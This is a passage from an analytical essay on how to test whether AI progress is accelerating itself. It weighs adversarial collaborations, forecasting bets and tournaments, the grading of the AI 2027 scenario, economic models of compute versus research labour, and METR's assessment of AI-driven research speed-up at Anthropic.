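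The flattening at the bottom and the steepening at the top partly offset each other, so Killingsworth saw a straight line in the averages. Kahneman and Deaton overstated the plateau because their yes-or-no questions could not distinguish fairly happy people from very happy ones. At high incomes, the average score on their positive questions was already 89 percent of the maximum. All these effects are small, with median happiness differing by only about five points on a 100-point scale between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000.

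This success is weaker evidence for the method than it appears. The data already existed, and Killingsworth and colleagues write that they developed the details of their explanation over many versions. They mention no record of what Killingsworth or Kahneman would have concluded if the hypothesis had failed. Deaton, Kahneman's coauthor on the 2010 study, took no part, so the agreement includes only one of that study's two authors.

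Their starting point could still help in the AI dispute, because each man treated the other's finding as something any answer had to explain. Sceptics of self-acceleration could likewise accept that AI already speeds up some research, and supporters could accept that past software gains came while compute was growing.

### A dispute about consciousness that continued

The Cogitate Consortium, a group of neuroscientists, tested two theories of consciousness under much stricter rules. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a central part. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on a network's power to influence itself, and its proponents think this network is mainly at the back of the brain.

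*An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) sets out the plan. Proponents of both theories endorsed the predictions. The plan divided possible outcomes into passes, failures and less conclusive negative results that the methods' limits might explain. It assigned the work to six laboratories with no stake in either theory.

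*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reported the results in *Nature*. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects and symbols for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Researchers recorded their brain activity with magnetic resonance scanners, magnetic sensors outside the head or electrodes inside the skull. The theorists took no part in data collection or analysis.

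An important prediction of each theory failed. Workspace theorists had predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when an image appeared and another when it disappeared. In the main analysis, none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed this pattern. Ten electrodes elsewhere in the brain did, so the analysis could detect it. Integrated information theorists had predicted lasting synchrony between areas at the back of the brain, but the researchers found only brief synchrony. That failure is less certain, because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas the prediction concerned.

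The theorists still disputed what the results meant. Ferrante and colleagues gave the neutral team's interpretation, let each group of theorists add its own, and declined to name a winner. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) notes that workspace theorists have published their own interpretation of the same data.

One reason is that the experiment tested where and when brain activity occurs, rather than the mathematical or computational core of either theory. The consortium acknowledged that theorists could revise their claims about the brain and keep the core. The results also depended on how synchrony was measured. The registered measure supported neither theory, but an exploratory one showed links with the prefrontal cortex at about the time workspace theorists had predicted. The consortium also had no formal rule for combining results across predictions and recording methods, which Ferrante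 and colleagues say the field urgently needs.

Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi, who represented integrated information theory, are still using the approach. They co-wrote *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026), which sets out further tests in monkeys and mice. But planning for the human study began in 2018, according to The New York Times (2025), seven years before the results came out. A test of whether AI progress is accelerating itself would span several generations of AI systems if it took as long.

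### Help from AI

Language models might shorten the preparation. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, June 2026) describes a dispute about why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display. The two camps disagreed about whether viewers overestimate more when the faces belong to a group that is also a minority in the viewers' own community.

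Language models extracted each camp's claims, organised them and proposed initial experiments. The human researchers refined these into two preregistered experiments that varied the ethnicity of the minority faces and of the participants' communities. People overestimated the share of minority faces, and by more when that group was also a minority in their community. After seeing the results, the two camps moved closer in their confidence in the key hypotheses.

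The researchers did not compare this process with a collaboration without AI, so it is unclear whether the models contributed to the convergence. They suggest that AI can serve as an impartial observer and make the process seem fairer. That may be harder to accept in a dispute about AI progress, because the companies that build the models have a stake in the answer.

### Which steps make reinterpretation harder

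The evidence for which steps work comes from a handful of cases, not controlled comparisons. Restating the other side's view and listing cruxes help opponents choose a good test, but leave them free to reinterpret the result. Agreeing on a measure restricts them more, provided they also agree on the analysis and on how much exploratory results will count. They also need to show that the test can detect the predicted effect. In the consciousness study, the ten electrodes outside the prefrontal cortex made it hard for workspace theorists to blame the analysis, but sparse coverage of early visual areas let the other side argue that the test could have missed the effect they predicted.

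The most important step is for opponents to record in advance how far an unwelcome result should lower confidence in the larger claim. The Cogitate plan specified which results would count against each theory, but a theorist could accept a failed prediction and still decide afterwards how much it mattered. Recording likelihood ratios beforehand would leave less room to do that.

A recorded ratio lets the arbiter check whether people have followed their own numbers, though it doesn't force anyone to change their mind. In the illustration with constant compute, the recorded ratio of 12 means that a speed-up should raise the sceptics' probability from 10 percent to about 57 percent. A sceptic who reports 15 percent has treated the ratio as about 1.6. The arbiter can then ask what the sceptic learned during the test that justifies the difference.

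## What happened when earlier AI predictions came due?

Several numerical predictions about AI came due in 2025 and 2026, but there is little sign that the results changed anyone's mind about the larger questions behind them. Most were about how capable AI would be by a certain date, and people can disagree about that for reasons unrelated to whether AI progress accelerates itself.

### A bet on a mathematics contest

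In September 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who both work on the risks of advanced AI, debated how suddenly it would transform the world. They started from a 2018 essay in which Christiano predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year. Christiano reasoned that an extremely powerful AI would be preceded by a slightly weaker one, which would itself greatly speed up the economy.

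In the transcript by Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky expects growth to stay at about 5 percent a year until an AI kills everyone. He doubts that having 95 percent of a technology guarantees even a tenth of its effect, and gives chimpanzees, whose brains have most of the human design, as a counterexample. He also points to self-improvement. An AI might be able to edit its own source code and run experiments on copies of itself, which people can't do, and each version could then be better at building the next. He presents this as one possible route and warns readers not to treat it as the basis of his whole view.

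This disagreement is hard to bet on, because Yudkowsky could win only when the world was about to end. Christiano suggested settling earlier, for example if output grew by 50 percent in one year after growing by less than 10 percent the year before, but he found such conditions arbitrary. Yudkowsky named events that he thought fitted Christiano's view better than his own, such as someone spending $10 trillion on training a single model, but Christiano didn't expect that in time either. They also disagreed about AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program. Yudkowsky thought it had broken the trend in Go performance with few new ideas. Christiano told him in a follow-up discussion, which included Cotra, that he was overestimating the jump.

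Christiano and Yudkowsky found one clear disagreement, about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students with six difficult problems. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8 percent chance that an AI built before the contest could win a gold medal in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said at least 16 percent, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16. Christiano also gave a 4 percent chance that an AI could solve the hardest problem in one of those contests, but Yudkowsky gave no probability for that.

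In July 2025, experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, exactly enough for gold. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) notes that both models solved the first five problems but not the sixth, which was the hardest. The contest's graders certified Google's score, while OpenAI had three former medallists grade its model's proofs. A prediction market on the question resolved to yes, and according to a comment under Christiano's post, he confirmed the result.

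### What a ratio of 2 measures

Yudkowsky had given a gold medal a probability of 16 percent and Christiano 8 percent, so the result favors Yudkowsky by a likelihood ratio of 2. That is one bit of evidence, the credit Christiano had promised him in advance. Without a gold medal, the ratio would have favored Christiano by 0.92 / 0.84, or about 1.1, which is an eighth of a bit. Someone who had trusted the two men equally would now give Yudkowsky two-thirds of the weight. Four such wins in total on independent bets would raise that above 90 percent. Christiano soon withdrew his advice to double Yudkowsky's weight because neither of them had studied the question carefully.

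The ratio between two people's forecasts of a result can be used to compare how well they forecast. Testing a mechanism requires a different ratio, between the probabilities of the same result under two accounts of what drives progress. In the illustration with constant compute, the camps' forecasts of a speed-up differed by a factor of about 4.7, although both accepted a ratio of 12 between the accounts. A result can also favor one forecaster without favoring either account. Suppose that, whichever account is true, one person thinks a gold medal is 16 percent likely and another thinks it is 8 percent likely. A gold medal would then double the first person's credit relative to the second's, but it would not change either person's view on self-acceleration.

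The bet was closer to this second case. Yudkowsky and Christiano both took seriously the possibility that AI research done by AI would lead to very rapid change, so neither was defending the input-driven account. They disagreed about how gradual the lead-up would be. Christiano doubted that much could be learned from the contest even about that, because few people had worked on automated theorem proving. There was no trend to extrapolate, and a surprise there was weak evidence about fields where many companies compete.

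Christiano wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 percent, and his probability of a hard (very abrupt) takeoff from 30 to 50 percent. The second change implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. Since he gave the medal an 8 percent chance, the averaging rule implies that the absence of a medal would have lowered his 30 percent only to about 28. The contest therefore had a value of information (VOI) for him of just over 1 percent of the most he could learn about a hard takeoff.

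He had also said that he would change his view less if an AI won gold in only some years without solving the hardest problems, which is what happened. In the discussion under his post, he gives no new estimate of a hard takeoff, and Yudkowsky does not say what his own win implied. One reader said they had "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were."

Luck in the choice of problems made the medal even less informative. Before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025) pointed out that Google's AlphaProof, a specialised system for writing formal proofs, had already solved four of the six problems from the 2024 contest. Afterwards, Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than anything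 they had solved. With a different mix of problems, the same models might have missed gold or shown more of what they could do.

The way OpenAI got its result doesn't favour either account. Its researcher Noam Brown credited a colleague's idea that few others had believed in, and a model that could think for hours. Supporters of the input-driven account can cite the human idea and the hours of computing, but supporters of the self-acceleration account never claimed that AI was already doing most of the research in 2025.

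### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people from June to October 2022. Some were experts in the subjects and others were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of forecasting and discussion. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

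The Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, reports that the median expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. It also reports that the debate barely narrowed the gap.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compares the probabilities each group gave with what happened. Four of the questions concerned AI benchmarks, including MATH (mathematics problems), MMLU (knowledge of many academic subjects), and QuALITY (understanding of long texts).

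| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the experts were closer on all four questions. If the four results were independent, their ratios would multiply to about 65, strong evidence in the experts' favour. But general improvements in language models raised all four scores, so the true combined ratio may be little higher than the ratio for a single question.

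The experts also did no better overall. The accuracy of the tournament's most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both experts and superforecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts did so by more. For 2024, the median expert expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air and the median superforecaster 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts may have done better on AI partly because specialists tend to expect rapid progress in their own field, which happened to be right for AI but wrong for carbon capture.

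Participants who forecast near-term events well were about as worried about long-run risk as those who forecast badly. The Institute compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of how likely various catastrophes were by 2100, and every correlation was close to zero. The test might have missed a modest relationship because it used only 38 questions, many of them about slow-moving trends or rare events. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend, so skilled people had little chance to stand out on these questions.

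The absence of a correlation is less surprising if people disagree about what benchmarks mean. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, a survey of forecasts for 2025, found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. But someone can expect such intelligence later because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to it. Epoch AI regards this disagreement about benchmarks as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, a forecaster who expects rapid AI progress, and Mechanize, a company working to automate jobs. Two forecasters who differ in this way could make the same prediction for every benchmark, be equally accurate and still disagree about when high-level machine intelligence will arrive.

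More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent, so a yes would favour the experts by a likelihood ratio of 9. It would not show whether AI research labour or growing compute had produced the result.

### Grading AI 2027

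*AI 2027* is more directly about self-acceleration. Lifland, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and others published this scenario in April 2025. In it, AI automates coding at a leading company, takes over more and more of the company's research, and becomes superintelligent, all during 2027. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, Lifland said the authors wanted the scenario to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. Detail made any particular prediction less likely to come true, but it gave them something to check. The timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing.

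In February 2026, the AI Futures Project checked the 2025 predictions in its AI 2027 scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each measurable prediction a pace, where 1 means events are on schedule and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast. The overall pace was about 0.65, so a year of the scenario was taking roughly a year and a half.

Individual predictions varied widely in accuracy. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix problems in real software, would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Compute grew roughly as predicted, though there was uncertainty about the largest training runs.

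The total also depends on how the results are averaged. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives 75 percent, because seven of them concerned compute. The authors preferred to average by category, which gives compute less weight. The result for AI's coding time horizon depends on which forecast it is compared with. This horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that AI completes 80 percent of the time. It was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the authors' 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the path they had originally published, which contained an error. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside assessment, judged reality to be only about a month behind the predictions.

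By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had raised its estimate to between 70 and 90 percent. It had also dropped older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores and the late-2025 compute figures, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that actual progress was catching up with the predictions.

Even a perfect score on these predictions would have been weak evidence of self-acceleration, because compute, revenue and benchmark scores could all rise on schedule under the input-driven account too. Suppose, for illustration, that a pace of 65 to 90 percent has a probability of 0.5 if the self-acceleration account is true and 0.4 if the input-driven account is true. The likelihood ratio is then 1.25, which would raise a sceptic's credence in self-acceleration from 10 percent to about 12 percent. The scenario's distinctive claim is about what happens after AI automates coding, which AI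 had not yet done when the authors graded the predictions.

The forecasters also use the grading in a way that tends to keep the takeoff in the forecast. If events are roughly on track, they estimate the pace and stretch the remaining timeline to match. At 65 percent of the predicted pace, the takeoff moved from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in compute and staff, they put it between mid-2028 and mid-2030. They can conclude that events have gone in a different direction entirely, but a slow pace alone changes only the date. They guessed that even by the end of 2026 it would be hard to be highly confident about whether a takeoff would begin in 2027.

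One of the graded predictions concerns the disputed mechanism. The scenario predicted that by the end of 2026, software research at the leading company would go 1.9 times as fast with AI as without it, a ratio called uplift. This was among the predictions furthest behind schedule, with a score of 17 percent in one version. Someone from the project explained on the blog Second Thoughts that the low score came mostly from a revised estimate of the starting level. After the scenario appeared, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published a trial in which experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI tools. The forecasters then lowered their estimate of what uplift had been in early 2025. By their new estimates, uplift reached the scenario's starting level only at the end of that year.

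The measurements are too uncertain to settle even how much AI helps with coding. In August 2026 Kokotajlo's best estimate was that AI sped up coding by a factor of 2. He treated 1.04, the bottom of the range in a later METR study, as something like a lower bound. Anthropic's staff had reported an average of 4. Even a precise figure would bear on self-acceleration only if it also showed whether the speed-up grows fast enough to offset the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

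The grading has changed the graders' own forecasts only slightly. In August, Kokotajlo brought forward by one month his forecast of when AI could replace a leading company's human programmers, citing progress at 75 percent of the scenario's pace. He and Lifland had seen the same results in February, but Kokotajlo's median for the time from full coding automation to superintelligence was about one year and Lifland's was about two. A reader of the August update asked whether they were failing to persuade each other. The grading could not have resolved their disagreement, because none of the resolved predictions measured how long that last stage would take.

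### A forecast that missed on software progress

An older forecast was wrong about the rate of algorithmic progress, which does matter to the dispute. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who took part in the follow-up discussion with Yudkowsky and Christiano, had used trends in spending, hardware and algorithms to estimate when transformative AI would arrive. In a retrospective quoted in a comment under the AI Futures Project's grading, the blogger Scott Alexander finds that Cotra was close on spending and the price of computation, but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30 percent a year when the actual figure was about 200 percent.

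The correction also raises estimates of r, the returns to software research. An improvement of 30 percent a year is 0.38 doublings, and 200 percent is 1.58. For the same growth in research input, the higher figure makes r about four times as large, which could raise it from well below the threshold for self-sustaining growth to above it. This result changes a number that both camps use in their arguments, which a gold medal does not.

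But the actual rate is hard to measure. Alexander attributes the error mainly to Cotra's source, which measured progress on matching AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. Researchers had already found most of the easy gains on that task, while more remained on harder ones, so estimates of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold depending on the task. Compute was also growing throughout the period, so if Ho is right that some algorithmic ideas help only in larger models, part of the 200 percent came from that growth, and r would be lower than calculated.

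## Why do published trends fail to separate the camps?

Published trends fail to separate the camps because research labour, compute and software efficiency have grown together. If a laboratory doubles its staff, triples its chips and triples its software efficiency in the same year, an outsider can't tell whether the efficiency gain came mainly from the extra people or from the experiments run on the extra chips. The difference matters because AI can quickly supply more labour, but not more chips.

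### Two accounts of the same history

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimate that since late 2022, compute has grown 3.7-fold a year (a natural-log growth rate of 1.3), staff 2.3-fold (0.85) and software efficiency about threefold (1.1). The compute and staff figures come from OpenAI's spending and headcount.

When growth is steady, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by that of research input. In the Cobb-Douglas form, research input grows at a weighted average of the rates for compute and staff:

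r = 1.1 / [compute elasticity × 1.3 + (1 − compute elasticity) × 0.85]

This is one equation with two unknowns, so any compute elasticity fits the history exactly if r is chosen to match.

| | Compute-heavy version | Labour-heavy version (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute elasticity | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| Yearly growth of research input | 1.15 | 0.90 |
| r | 0.96 | 1.23 |
| Yearly growth of software efficiency | 1.1 | 1.1 |
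| (1 − compute elasticity) × r | 0.32 | 1.11 |

The compute-heavy and labour-heavy versions produce the same past trends, and they would still match after ten more years of the same growth in staff and chips. They diverge when the mix of inputs changes, for example if compute stops growing while AI labour keeps growing. If AI did all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the loop would die out in the compute-heavy version and sustain itself in the labour-heavy one.

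Some evidence supports the compute-heavy version. If a company divides its research budget optimally, the share it spends on compute equals the compute elasticity. Ho and Whitfill put OpenAI's 2024 spending at about $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, a compute share of 59 percent. Adjustments for share-based pay and for staff who do no research raise that share to about 75 percent, and 0.67 is the midpoint of the two estimates. An elasticity of 0.10 would mean that OpenAI was spending far too much on compute.

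But a budget shows only how much compute matters at today's mix of chips and human researchers. If AI labour can readily replace compute, the elasticity will fall as AI labour becomes abundant, and the 2024 budget doesn't show whether that will happen.

The growth rate of software efficiency is even less certain. With a rate of 1.1, the loop sustains itself if the compute elasticity is below about 0.16. Ho's best guess, in his essay for Epoch AI, is that software efficiency grows about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to 50-fold. At tenfold, the loop sustains itself at any elasticity below about 0.53. At 50-fold, it would sustain itself even at 0.67, and at twofold it would not sustain itself at any elasticity, so Ho's interval is consistent with both camps' conclusions.

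Some measured software progress may also be due to growth in compute. Ho describes an experiment that compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older type. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute in small training runs and 26 times less in runs 30 times larger. A laboratory that scaled up its runs without any new ideas would therefore have recorded a further fourfold gain in software efficiency.

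### Task horizons and capability scores

METR's time horizon is the best-known trend in AI capabilities. It usually requires a model to succeed on half the tasks of a given length, while the version used to grade AI 2027 requires 80 percent. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR found that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, could work for "at least" 16 hours. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that the horizon has recently been doubling every three and a half months, or growing roughly tenfold a year.

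If inputs drive progress, time horizons should keep growing exponentially as long as inputs do. If AI progress is accelerating itself, the doubling time should eventually shorten. It already shortened once, in early 2024, and the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising faster at about the same time, but AI was doing very little AI research then.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to past data on four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributes it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. People developed these models, and laboratories then spent heavily on training and running them, so both camps can explain the best-documented acceleration so far.

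Another shortening of the doubling time would be more informative now, because AI does more of the research. But METR's current tasks can only measure horizons up to about 16 hours, so METR could not reliably tell whether the next models had reached 30 hours or 100.

The Epoch Capabilities Index has no such ceiling. It combines 37 benchmarks, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the index rises by about 15 points when training compute grows tenfold, and they assume that a tenfold gain in software efficiency adds the same amount. The index therefore can't show whether a gain came from more chips, human ideas or AI's ideas. Both accounts predict a straight line as long as chips and software improve at steady rates.

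An upward bend in the trend would be weak evidence of self-acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" because AI helps with some parts of model-building much more than others, especially where results are easy to check. For example, if the code that runs calculations on a laboratory's chips uses half their capacity, AI can improve that code by at most a factor of two. Capabilities would accelerate while AI was making this improvement, then slow again. An acceleration might also be limited to skills that are easy to test, which benchmarks measure best.

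Todd also considers evidence other than benchmarks. Revenue at the leading AI companies seems to be accelerating, mainly because of Anthropic, and compute prices may be rising, as one would expect if algorithms were improving quickly relative to the supply of chips. But higher revenue also pays for more compute, and any surge in demand for AI would raise the price of chips.

### How much of the work AI does

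*When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up its own development, and offers evidence from inside Anthropic instead. The company says Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.

Both camps predict that the share of code written by AI will approach 100 percent, so a rise in that share barely favours either account. The share measures how much coding has been automated, but the camps disagree about what happens after automation. It also has little room left to rise, and the remaining code may be the hardest to hand over.

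Anthropic's R&D Automation Index covers more of the research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

The index is again likely to keep rising under either account, but a stall would be informative. Suppose it has a 90 percent chance of passing 50 percent by the end of 2027 if the self-acceleration account is true and a 75 percent chance if the input-driven account is true. The likelihood ratio would then be 1.2 if the index passed 50 percent and 0.4 if it fell short. Falling short would count against the self-acceleration account more than passing would count for it, because AI has to take over most research before it can sustain an acceleration alone.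 These probabilities are invented, and the real ratios are unknown.

Growth in AI labour is partly growth in compute, because the AI systems that do research run on chips. OpenAI's 100-fold increase in the share of research compute going to internal coding models was also a large new investment in research. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much any laboratory spends on running AI for research. Without those data, outsiders can't tell how much of the growth in AI labour came from better models and how much came from more chips.

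### Has AI doubled the pace at Anthropic?

Anthropic also tests for a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress due to AI, which is closer to what the camps dispute. In August 2026 it said publicly that the gain from AI was significant but had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version of the same document. Its central estimate there was a speedup just below 2x, and it considered a value above 2x plausible. METR calculated 1.97x from one of the private indicators.

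METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they examined internal data and held about fifteen interviews. Their report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is the strongest published evidence of an acceleration, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably improving at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but that METR would not have been surprised by a multiple of 1.3 or 3.

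The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. The estimate also depends on unreleased models. TheZvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) notes that the public models alone could still be read as a single jump followed by the old pace.

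METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the pace of progress has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the old rate. At the ends of METR's plausible range, the figure would be about 1.2 or 2.6. That estimate is too imprecise to show whether Anthropic has crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy, although Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that it appeared to have done so.

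The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR saying it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. That removes one explanation sceptics might have offered. But training compute does not include the compute used to run experiments and AI researchers.

A lasting doubling could also occur on the input-driven account. As an illustration, suppose AI does all the research and compute keeps growing at 1.3 a year. AI labour then grows with both the number of chips and software efficiency, so research input grows at

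1.3 + (1 − compute elasticity) × growth rate of software efficiency

Software efficiency grows at r times this rate. With the compute-heavy values, it settles at about 1.8 a year, up from 1.1. Capability scores also depend on training compute, which Cunningham and colleagues estimate grows four- to fivefold each year. If compute keeps growing at that rate, scores rise about 1.3 times as fast as before.

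If software efficiency was already growing tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, the same calculation gives 2.4 times. The loop still isn't self-sustaining, because r is then about 2.0 and (1 − 0.67) × 2.0 is only 0.66. A permanent doubling would therefore rule out some versions of the input-driven account but not others. In the labour-heavy version, the pace would keep rising past 2 rather than settle.

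The doubling is still useful as a safety threshold, since faster progress leaves less time to prepare, whatever its cause. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the rate of progress determines how quickly the risks increase. METR saw no significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress, but TheZvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which would help outsiders judge how much the acceleration depends on compute. McCandlish defends the redactions, arguing that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could give competitors a roadmap.

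The report moved the AI Futures Project and Paul Christiano towards shorter timelines, according to *Quickly, There’s No Time* by TheZvi, who had expected something similar and changed little. These were mostly people who already took self-acceleration seriously. *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, on the blog Noahpinion, responds that deciding how much of the report to believe takes a lot of guesswork because the data aren't public.

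### What staff productivity can show

METR also asked Anthropic staff how much AI helped them. Those using the most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with a previous model. These figures came from informal polls and interviews.

Other measurements are much lower. In a survey of technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and three times as fast. Controlled trials found even less benefit. METR (2026) found that programmers took 19 percent longer with AI in early 2025. In a later trial, programmers who returned from the first took 18 percent less time with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. Newly recruited programmers took only 4 percent less time. The true effect could be much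 larger, because the later trial missed programmers and tasks for which AI may help most.

METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that a staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and question framing. METR's previous research had also shown that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get.

This uncertainty makes it hard to infer the compute elasticity from a speed-up. Suppose for illustration that λ is 1, so doubling research input doubles the pace of software progress. If staff are 12 times as productive, the pace immediately rises by a factor of 12^0.33, or about 2.3, in the compute-heavy version. In the labour-heavy version, a productivity gain of only a factor of 2.5 produces the same speed-up. A sceptic who accepts the staff's figure of 12 and a supporter who thinks the true figure is 2.5 can therefore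 both explain the same result.

### How strong is the loop?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that AI systems were doing more and more of the work of creating their successors, and urged AI companies to slow down. Sceptics can accept his description, but they doubt that the process is strong enough to continue without more chips, staff and money.

The same month, the futurist Ramez Naam estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the self-improvement loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Noahpinion, which published the essay, lists his main reasons: AI can automate only short pieces of the research process, each gain in capability should increase research speed by less than the last, and further acceleration would take exponentially more compute and money. He also saw no sign that AI progress was accelerating.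 METR's assessment, published two months later, is evidence against that last point but has little bearing on the others.

Cunningham and colleagues reach a milder version of Naam's conclusion, that the loop is currently too weak. They multiply three quantities, and the loop sustains itself if the product exceeds 1:

returns to research × extra research effort per index point × index points gained from better software

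They set returns to research, which is the same ratio as r, at 1 because they take both software efficiency and research effort to be tripling each year. From Epoch AI's data, they estimate that the index gains 6.5 points when software efficiency grows by a factor of e. The remaining term, the increase in research effort for each index point, must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. They found almost no direct evidence for this term, so they based their estimate of 9 percent on the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported over 16 index points.

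Their conclusion depends heavily on two of the numbers they had to assume. The table below uses their method to show how much stronger the loop would have to be under other assumptions. The tenfold column uses Ho's best guess for software progress, which raises the returns to research to about 2.1. The lower productivity gains come from METR's survey, whose respondents were not all AI researchers, so the table is only illustrative.

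| Productivity gain over 16 index points | Software efficiency grows threefold a year | Software efficiency grows tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 1.8 times stronger | Already strong enough |
| 2-fold | 3.6 times stronger | 1.7 times stronger |
| 1.4-fold | 7.3 times stronger | 3.5 times stronger |

One corner of the table matches Naam's view, and the opposite corner implies that a self-sustaining acceleration has already begun. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high. They also think research effort rises by less than staff productivity, because labour is only one part of research. Both points make the lower rows more plausible.

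However, averaging over 16 points could hide a recent increase. Anthropic staff doubled their estimates of their own productivity within a few months. If their estimates are accurate and the models gained fewer than about four and a half index points in that time, the loop would be above the threshold, even with software efficiency growing only threefold a year.

Some direct evidence also suggests that the returns to AI labour fall quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR study of AI agents that tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human work cost about $2,500 per 1 percent of speed-up, and its returns declined much more slowly. The study covered only one task, and the agents' progress curve came from a single run.

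In a separate note (METR 2026), two of the paper's nine economists call their calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They considered whether shortages of data, training compute or experiments might make an acceleration fizzle out, and did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

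## What would a slowdown in compute growth reveal?

If compute stopped growing while research labour kept growing, the pace of software progress would show how much that progress had depended on each. Steady growth can't show this because the two inputs have risen together. No event so far has fully separated them, but several come close enough to be worth examining.

### If compute stood still

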